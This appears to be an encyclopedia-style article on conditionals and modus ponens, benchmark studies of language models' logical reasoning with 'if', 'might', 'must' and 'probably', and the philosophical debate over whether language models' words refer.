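In a parallel case from the same paper, a doctor knows that a patient has bronchitis, but she needn't accept that he would have the same symptoms if he had belonged to a genetic group that is mostly immune to the disease. Paolo Santorio pointed out to Mandelkern that this conditional is true on another reading, which holds fixed that the patient has bronchitis. Mandelkern replies that modus ponens has to work on every reading. A defender of modus ponens could still say that the reading changes between premise and conclusion, but Mandelkern thinks this unlikely because the doctor has the same information throughout.

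This paper is hard to reconcile with "If P, then P!". In 2020 Mandelkern sketched a positive theory that builds on McGee's, which violates Identity. A year later he defended Stalnaker's logic, in which modus ponens is valid, and left McGee's cases as a problem for future work.

### The 2024 experiment

Holliday and colleagues tested twenty-nine language models on a set of inferences that included McGee's argument. In a simpler question, they gave a model the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding", and asked whether it could infer that Mary wasn't there. There were 20 questions for each pattern. Another 20 used nonsense words (a "flugel" that was "blimmed"), so that knowledge of the world was no help, and further versions reversed the order of the premises. The researchers also compared the results of asking for a bare yes or no,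 giving some solved examples first, and telling the model to reason step by step before answering.

The overall scores cover only patterns whose validity is uncontroversial. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Bare yes or no | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (best bare score) | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
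| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |
| Code Llama 13B (worst bare score) | 45.3% | 53.5% |

Solved examples made no significant difference. AI companies have since replaced all these models, so the 2024 scores don't indicate what current models can do.

Almost every model made the very basic mistake of accepting that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once. But the models mostly agreed with people on inferences where people's judgments depart from the material conditional. For example, "If you strike the match, it will light" doesn't entail "If you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light", though it would if "if" were the material conditional. Holliday and colleagues warn that benchmarks which assume the material conditional will count correct answers to such questions as errors.

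The models that did best elsewhere all accepted McGee's argument when they could answer only yes or no. Reasoning step by step helped considerably, but most still accepted it surprisingly often.

The most interesting result concerns a dog named Fido. The models saw two versions of an inference:

- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It's not the case that he must be in the garden. So he is inside.
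- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So he is inside.

Many models accepted the "not must" version and rejected the "might not" version. They also accepted that "Fido might not be in the garden" entails "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden". These answers are inconsistent because that entailment leads from the premises of the "might not" version to those of the "not must" version, and the models had accepted that the latter imply Fido is inside.

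Philosophers disagree about whether the "not must" version is valid, so Holliday and colleagues left it out of the overall scores. But the inconsistency remains whichever side is right. The GPT-4 models showed it even with step-by-step reasoning. Leading models still often gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked all three questions in a single conversation, and how often depended strongly on the order of the questions. A likely explanation is that the models had learned the pattern "A or B; not B; so A" and applied it wherever the words fitted. The pattern fits "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" but not "Fido might not be in the garden".

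One limitation is that Holliday and colleagues compared the models with experts' published judgements and did not test any people themselves. Ordinary people might make some of the same mistakes. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. People who are told that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and that he hasn't mowed it, tend to conclude that he didn't get the money. Holliday and colleagues count inferences of this form as fallacies. The models in the newer study varied much more than the people did, and some followed the literal meaning throughout. Morosi and colleagues take that literal meaning to be the material conditional, but on Stalnaker's theory too, the premises in the lawn example leave open whether Paul got the money.

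### Later tests

The 2024 paper's public repository, *llm-logic*, contains the prompts, the code and the models' answers. It also includes answers from OpenAI's o1 models, which came out after the researchers submitted the paper, but the paper gives no scores for them.

Other groups have found similar inconsistencies with other words. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested how models reason about obligation and permission. "You must answer" entails "You may answer", so "It's not the case that you may answer" entails "It's not the case that you must answer". Even the best models they tested often judged the two inferences in such pairs differently.

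Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, turned to inferences with "probably". For example, "Savir will probably be at the party" and "Ashwin will probably be at the party" don't together imply that both will probably be there. A model that always answers yes can do well on a test where yes is usually right, so the researchers scored each of their 29 models separately on questions where the correct answer was yes and questions where it was no, and used the lower score. Only nine models beat chance, and the best scored 67.5%.

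This sounds worse than it is, at least for the strongest models. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and many of the models were small. Half the questions were also negatively worded, and some of those are ambiguous. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" can be a request for agreement, to which the natural answer is yes, but the researchers counted only "no" as correct. Claude Opus 4.7 got 78% right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and only 21% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". On positively worded questions, it was right about 89% of valid inferences and 87% of invalid ones. The ambiguity doesn't explain the weaker models' poor results, since only ten of the 29 models beat chance on the positive questions alone.

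*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo 2026) shows more clearly how much depends on step-by-step reasoning. Andrieu and Sileo gave models explicit rules about which possible worlds one can reach from which, then asked what follows. For example, suppose a signal is active in the current world. If every route runs both ways, it follows that from every world one can reach, one can get to a world where the signal is active, because one can always come back. It doesn't follow if the rule is instead that any two steps can be combined into one. Each problem came with two sets of rules that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right.

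Random guessing would get 25% of these pairs right, and a model that ignored the change of rules would get none. Without reasoning mode, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best with 65%. With reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose to 88.1% on the same questions. That gain is far larger than step-by-step prompting gave any model in 2024, and it makes low scores on bare yes-or-no tests a poor guide to what a model can do when it can reason before answering. But Andrieu and Sileo told the models the rules, whereas the Fido questions depend on knowing how "must" and "might" work in ordinary English. A model can be good at following stated rules and still get that wrong.

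## Whether language models' words refer

The reasoning tests mark a model's answers right or wrong, which assumes that the answers mean something. Some philosophers deny that they do, holding that a chatbot's "yes" only looks like the English word. People who build language technology are divided on the related question of whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. About half of those who answered a 2022 survey agreed that it could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

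Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, a linguist at NYU, took up one part of this dispute in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They ask whether the words that models produce *refer*, that is, stand for things in the world, as "Peano" stands for the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They call the thesis that these words do refer *referentiality*. They use "word" for any string of symbols, meaningful or not, so that everyone can agree that models produce words.

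"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" begins with a contrast based on an example of Hilary Putnam's. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to trace the shape "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. The question is whether the same sentence produced by a language model is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

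Whether a model's words refer matters to anyone who wants to check what it writes. In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy point out that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, we can't say that the biography's false claims about him are false, but they still reject Mandelkern and Linzen's argument.

The sceptic's case is easy to state. A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple and couldn't sort apples from oranges. All it receives is *form*, symbols in a certain order, and form doesn't settle what the symbols stand for. So nothing connects the model's "apple" with apples. (Many current models also train on images, but Mandelkern and Linzen's answer doesn't depend on that.)

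### Reference without knowledge

The sceptic assumes that people's words refer because of what people know or have experienced. Mandelkern and Linzen reject this assumption on the basis of *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Putnam and Saul Kripke made the classic case for externalism in the 1970s.

Suppose Luke first hears of Peano by reading the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and then repeats the claim in a message. His only substantial belief about Peano is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. If Luke's beliefs determined what his words refer to, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano.

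On this view, the word's *natural history* connects it to Peano. This history is the chain of causes and uses that runs from Luke back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano, and the ants' trail has no such chain behind it.

Putnam's best-known example separates a word's history from its speakers' beliefs. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet an Earthling who says "There is no water on Twin Earth" is right. "Water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because the word's history involves a different liquid on each planet.

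Sometimes speakers also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false. According to Putnam, this is because ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever trees the experts call beeches.

### Water, oxygen and "here"

Ostertag objects in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history explains less than this. An explanation of why one thing happened and not another has to cite a difference between them. If John developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and his friends didn't, it helps to know that only John had untreated syphilis. The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since XYZ plays no part in that history on Earth. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because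 every sample of water that anyone ever pointed at also contained oxygen, so the same history leads back to both.

He argues that experts don't solve the problem, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the job. A chemist will accept ordinary water for a warm water bath, but may not when studying the effects of isotopes.

Ostertag considers the reply that an externalist who has explained why "water" refers to H2O needn't also explain why it doesn't refer to each alternative. He answers that the explanation is still empty once everybody knows that the history also leads to oxygen.

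A better reply is that the objection concerns how people first fixed the reference of "water". They did fix it somehow, since the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, and the explanation may well involve what early speakers had in mind or could recognise. The reference is already fixed by the time the word reaches a model's training text, so the model only has to pass it on. Mandelkern and Linzen don't give this reply in their paper, which came out before Ostertag's, though they do say that the training text has "histories of referential use". If they adopted the reply, they could no longer hold that reference rests on causal history alone, without anybody's beliefs or abilities. They would still have to explain what passing a reference on requires.

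Baggio and Murphy argue against externalism itself. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on concepts and other structures in people's minds. They note that Mandelkern and Linzen concentrate on names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to. "Here" is harder still, because what it refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. These examples limit Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion but don't refute it, since "Peano" can refer in a model's output even if "here" doesn't.

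The internalists' deeper objection is that words never refer, whoever produces them. People refer, by using words with certain intentions. Internalists agree that Luke's message is false, but only relative to our internal models of the world. But everybody's internal model could be wrong. If everyone came to believe that Peano had proved the theorem, Luke's message would match their models and still be false. Mandelkern and Linzen don't press this point against internalism, but it follows easily from what they say about Luke.

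Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing philosophical would follow if this model became fluent. An externalist can accept this, because the trails have no history that leads back to Peano. The model's "Peano" therefore wouldn't refer to him, though an ordinary model's might.

They propose that a model's text can be *about* Peano even though none of its words refer to him, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. They hope this will let people check whether the text is true. But "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because of where one particular man taught, so aboutness would have to single him out. It is then hard to see how aboutness differs from reference.

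### From training text to output

If history fixes what people's words refer to, the sceptic's argument fails. Form doesn't fix reference, but the text that models learn from is more than form, because it consists largely of words that people have used to refer. Those words have histories whether or not a model can detect them, just as Luke's word has its history even though he is wrong about it.

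This defeats one argument against the view that models' words refer, but it doesn't show that they do. A model's use of "Peano" also has to continue the chain in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say that they have no decisive argument that it does. They stay closer to orthodox externalism than some of their predecessors. Cappelen and Dever argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that existing externalist theories were too centred on human beings and needed revision before they could apply to AI, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories are at least initially convincing as they stand.

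Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a different way to continue the chain, one that doesn't require a model to belong to a speech community or have a mind. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a broken photocopier, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the copied word has the right causal connection to the original. They call this *derivative* reference.

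Language models also produce new sentences, so the account has to cover those too. A program that picks single words at random from human writing copies each word along with its reference, but the resulting strings aren't meaningful sentences, even if one happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models differ because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. Models trained on ordinary text produce intelligible text, but would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a new sentence from a model can be meaningful as a whole, even if it is false.

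Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have this sensitivity. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If the training text had come from speakers of English\* and had the same statistical patterns, the model would have turned out exactly the same. That seems right, but the example changes what the text means without making it less intelligible, since speakers of English\* would understand it perfectly.

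The photocopier comparison also helps answer the objection that models process *tokens*, which are often fragments of words. Baggio and Murphy doubt that such fragments have histories of use. Their example is "motionlessness", which the GPT-4 tokeniser splits into "motion" and "lessness". But a photocopier doesn't process words either, since it responds only to ink on a page. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such low-level details don't matter as long as the machine reliably turns words into words.

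Philosophers are still arguing about whether models inherit reference from people. Steffen Koch's *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) defends a Kripkean account of names and kind terms in models' output. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), objects that this strategy is needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position, on which a model's names don't continue human chains of reference, but its outputs can still be true or false because their reference comes from the designers' intentions. Lederman and Mahowald had already raised a problem for appeals to designers' intentions. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot's words to have meaning.

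### Intentions and the speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen's own case for reference rests on membership of the speech community. Models such as ChatGPT converse in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen treat this as initial evidence only, and they consider what else membership might require.

Referring may require the ability to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This shouldn't be a special problem for models, because these inferences depend on connections between words, which models learn from text. Models' mistakes with "if" and "might" are of a different kind.

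A more serious requirement is intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, your use of it no longer refers to the emperor. Ostertag emphasises this requirement. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts both.

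Mandelkern and Linzen separate several things that an intention requirement could mean:

- **Thick:** the speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever fits her substantial beliefs about the thing. Luke's case rules this out, because the person who fits his belief is Gödel.
- **Thin, explicit:** she must think something like "I mean whoever my speech community calls 'Peano'". This asks too much, since many people who refer successfully never think about speech communities.
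- **Thin, implicit:** she must have some unspoken sense of belonging to a speech community, and intend her words to refer in line with their history there. A small child can do this.

Luke meets the implicit requirement, but ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it, and they warn against requiring more of models than of children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't meet even an implicit requirement. The same kind of network can learn from amino acid sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its numbers shows that they stand for language. And training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are to predict tokens.

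These arguments infer what a model can represent from how people built and trained it. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should settle such questions by studying the representations that models form. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, cites findings of this kind, including that models have internal features corresponding to particular entities. Such features aren't intentions, and Rhee doesn't think that models refer as people do. He accepts the appeal to natural history but finds it incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a model selects and uses the many things associated with a name. That is a good question about how models work, but it is less clearly a question about reference, since Luke can refer to Peano with almost nothing associated with the name.

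Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that intentions are necessary to resolve ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge her statement false, and conclude that her intention must have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They say a language model can't determine which kind it is talking about, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means.

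That is true only at the start of processing, before the model adjusts the numbers in light of other words in the text. Mandelkern and Linzen had already made this reply when they discussed whether "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" refers to a fruit or a bird. They cite research finding that in BERT, an early language model, the adjusted numbers for different senses of a word form separate clusters. The history of each sense can then determine what it refers to. This explains how a model's "bat" could refer to the animal without any intention, though it doesn't explain away the judgement about Sita.

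Stone and Stojnić (2026) challenge the intention requirement most directly in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, arguing that intentions don't determine the meanings of people's words either. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant has said something false, and loses the point, despite never intending to use the word "rats". The aardvark's name is a new word that happens to be spelled like the emperor's. The example shows that people can coin words, but not that they need a special intention each time they repeat an old one.

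The quiz example is a good objection to the idea that every word needs its own matching intention, but a weaker one to Mandelkern and Linzen's implicit requirement, because the contestant still intends to speak English in the ordinary way. Against that requirement, Stone and Stojnić rely on a comparison with chess programs. People treat a program's output as real chess moves, although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

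Mandelkern and Linzen close with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and referred to Peano. If they are right, isolation from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring. But Izzy is a human being who apparently wants to get out, so it is easy to believe that he has the necessary implicit intentions. His case doesn't resolve the doubt about whether models have them.

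### The speaker and the word

In an earlier draft, *Do Language Models Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) wrote that models "obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer" and probably belong to the relevant linguistic community. In the published paper, they dropped both claims and wrote only that the histories of the training text *may* be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the "obviously" sentence as if it came from the published paper, so part of their criticism targets a position that Mandelkern and Linzen had already softened.

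The title also changed, and the published one is only about models' words. Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. If Luke mixes up two names and writes "Peano" when he means Gödel, *he* refers to Gödel but his word refers to Peano. Lederman and Mahowald complained that the draft often moved between the two kinds of reference without comment. The difference is important because an agent may need beliefs and desires to refer, while a photocopied word can refer without them. Mandelkern and Linzen say that they won't directly address whether a model itself refers.

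Names that a model invents make it harder to separate the two questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and list some true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model had no history of use to inherit, and Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't cover such names. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. They take this as some evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well.

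Stone and Stojnić reply that a person could write the same description while trying to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but getting the facts wrong. They think the text would still be about Robespierre, so the writer's intention can't be what links the name to him. Externalists can accept this explanation, since Kripke allowed a description to fix what a new name refers to, as when astronomers name a planet nobody has seen yet.
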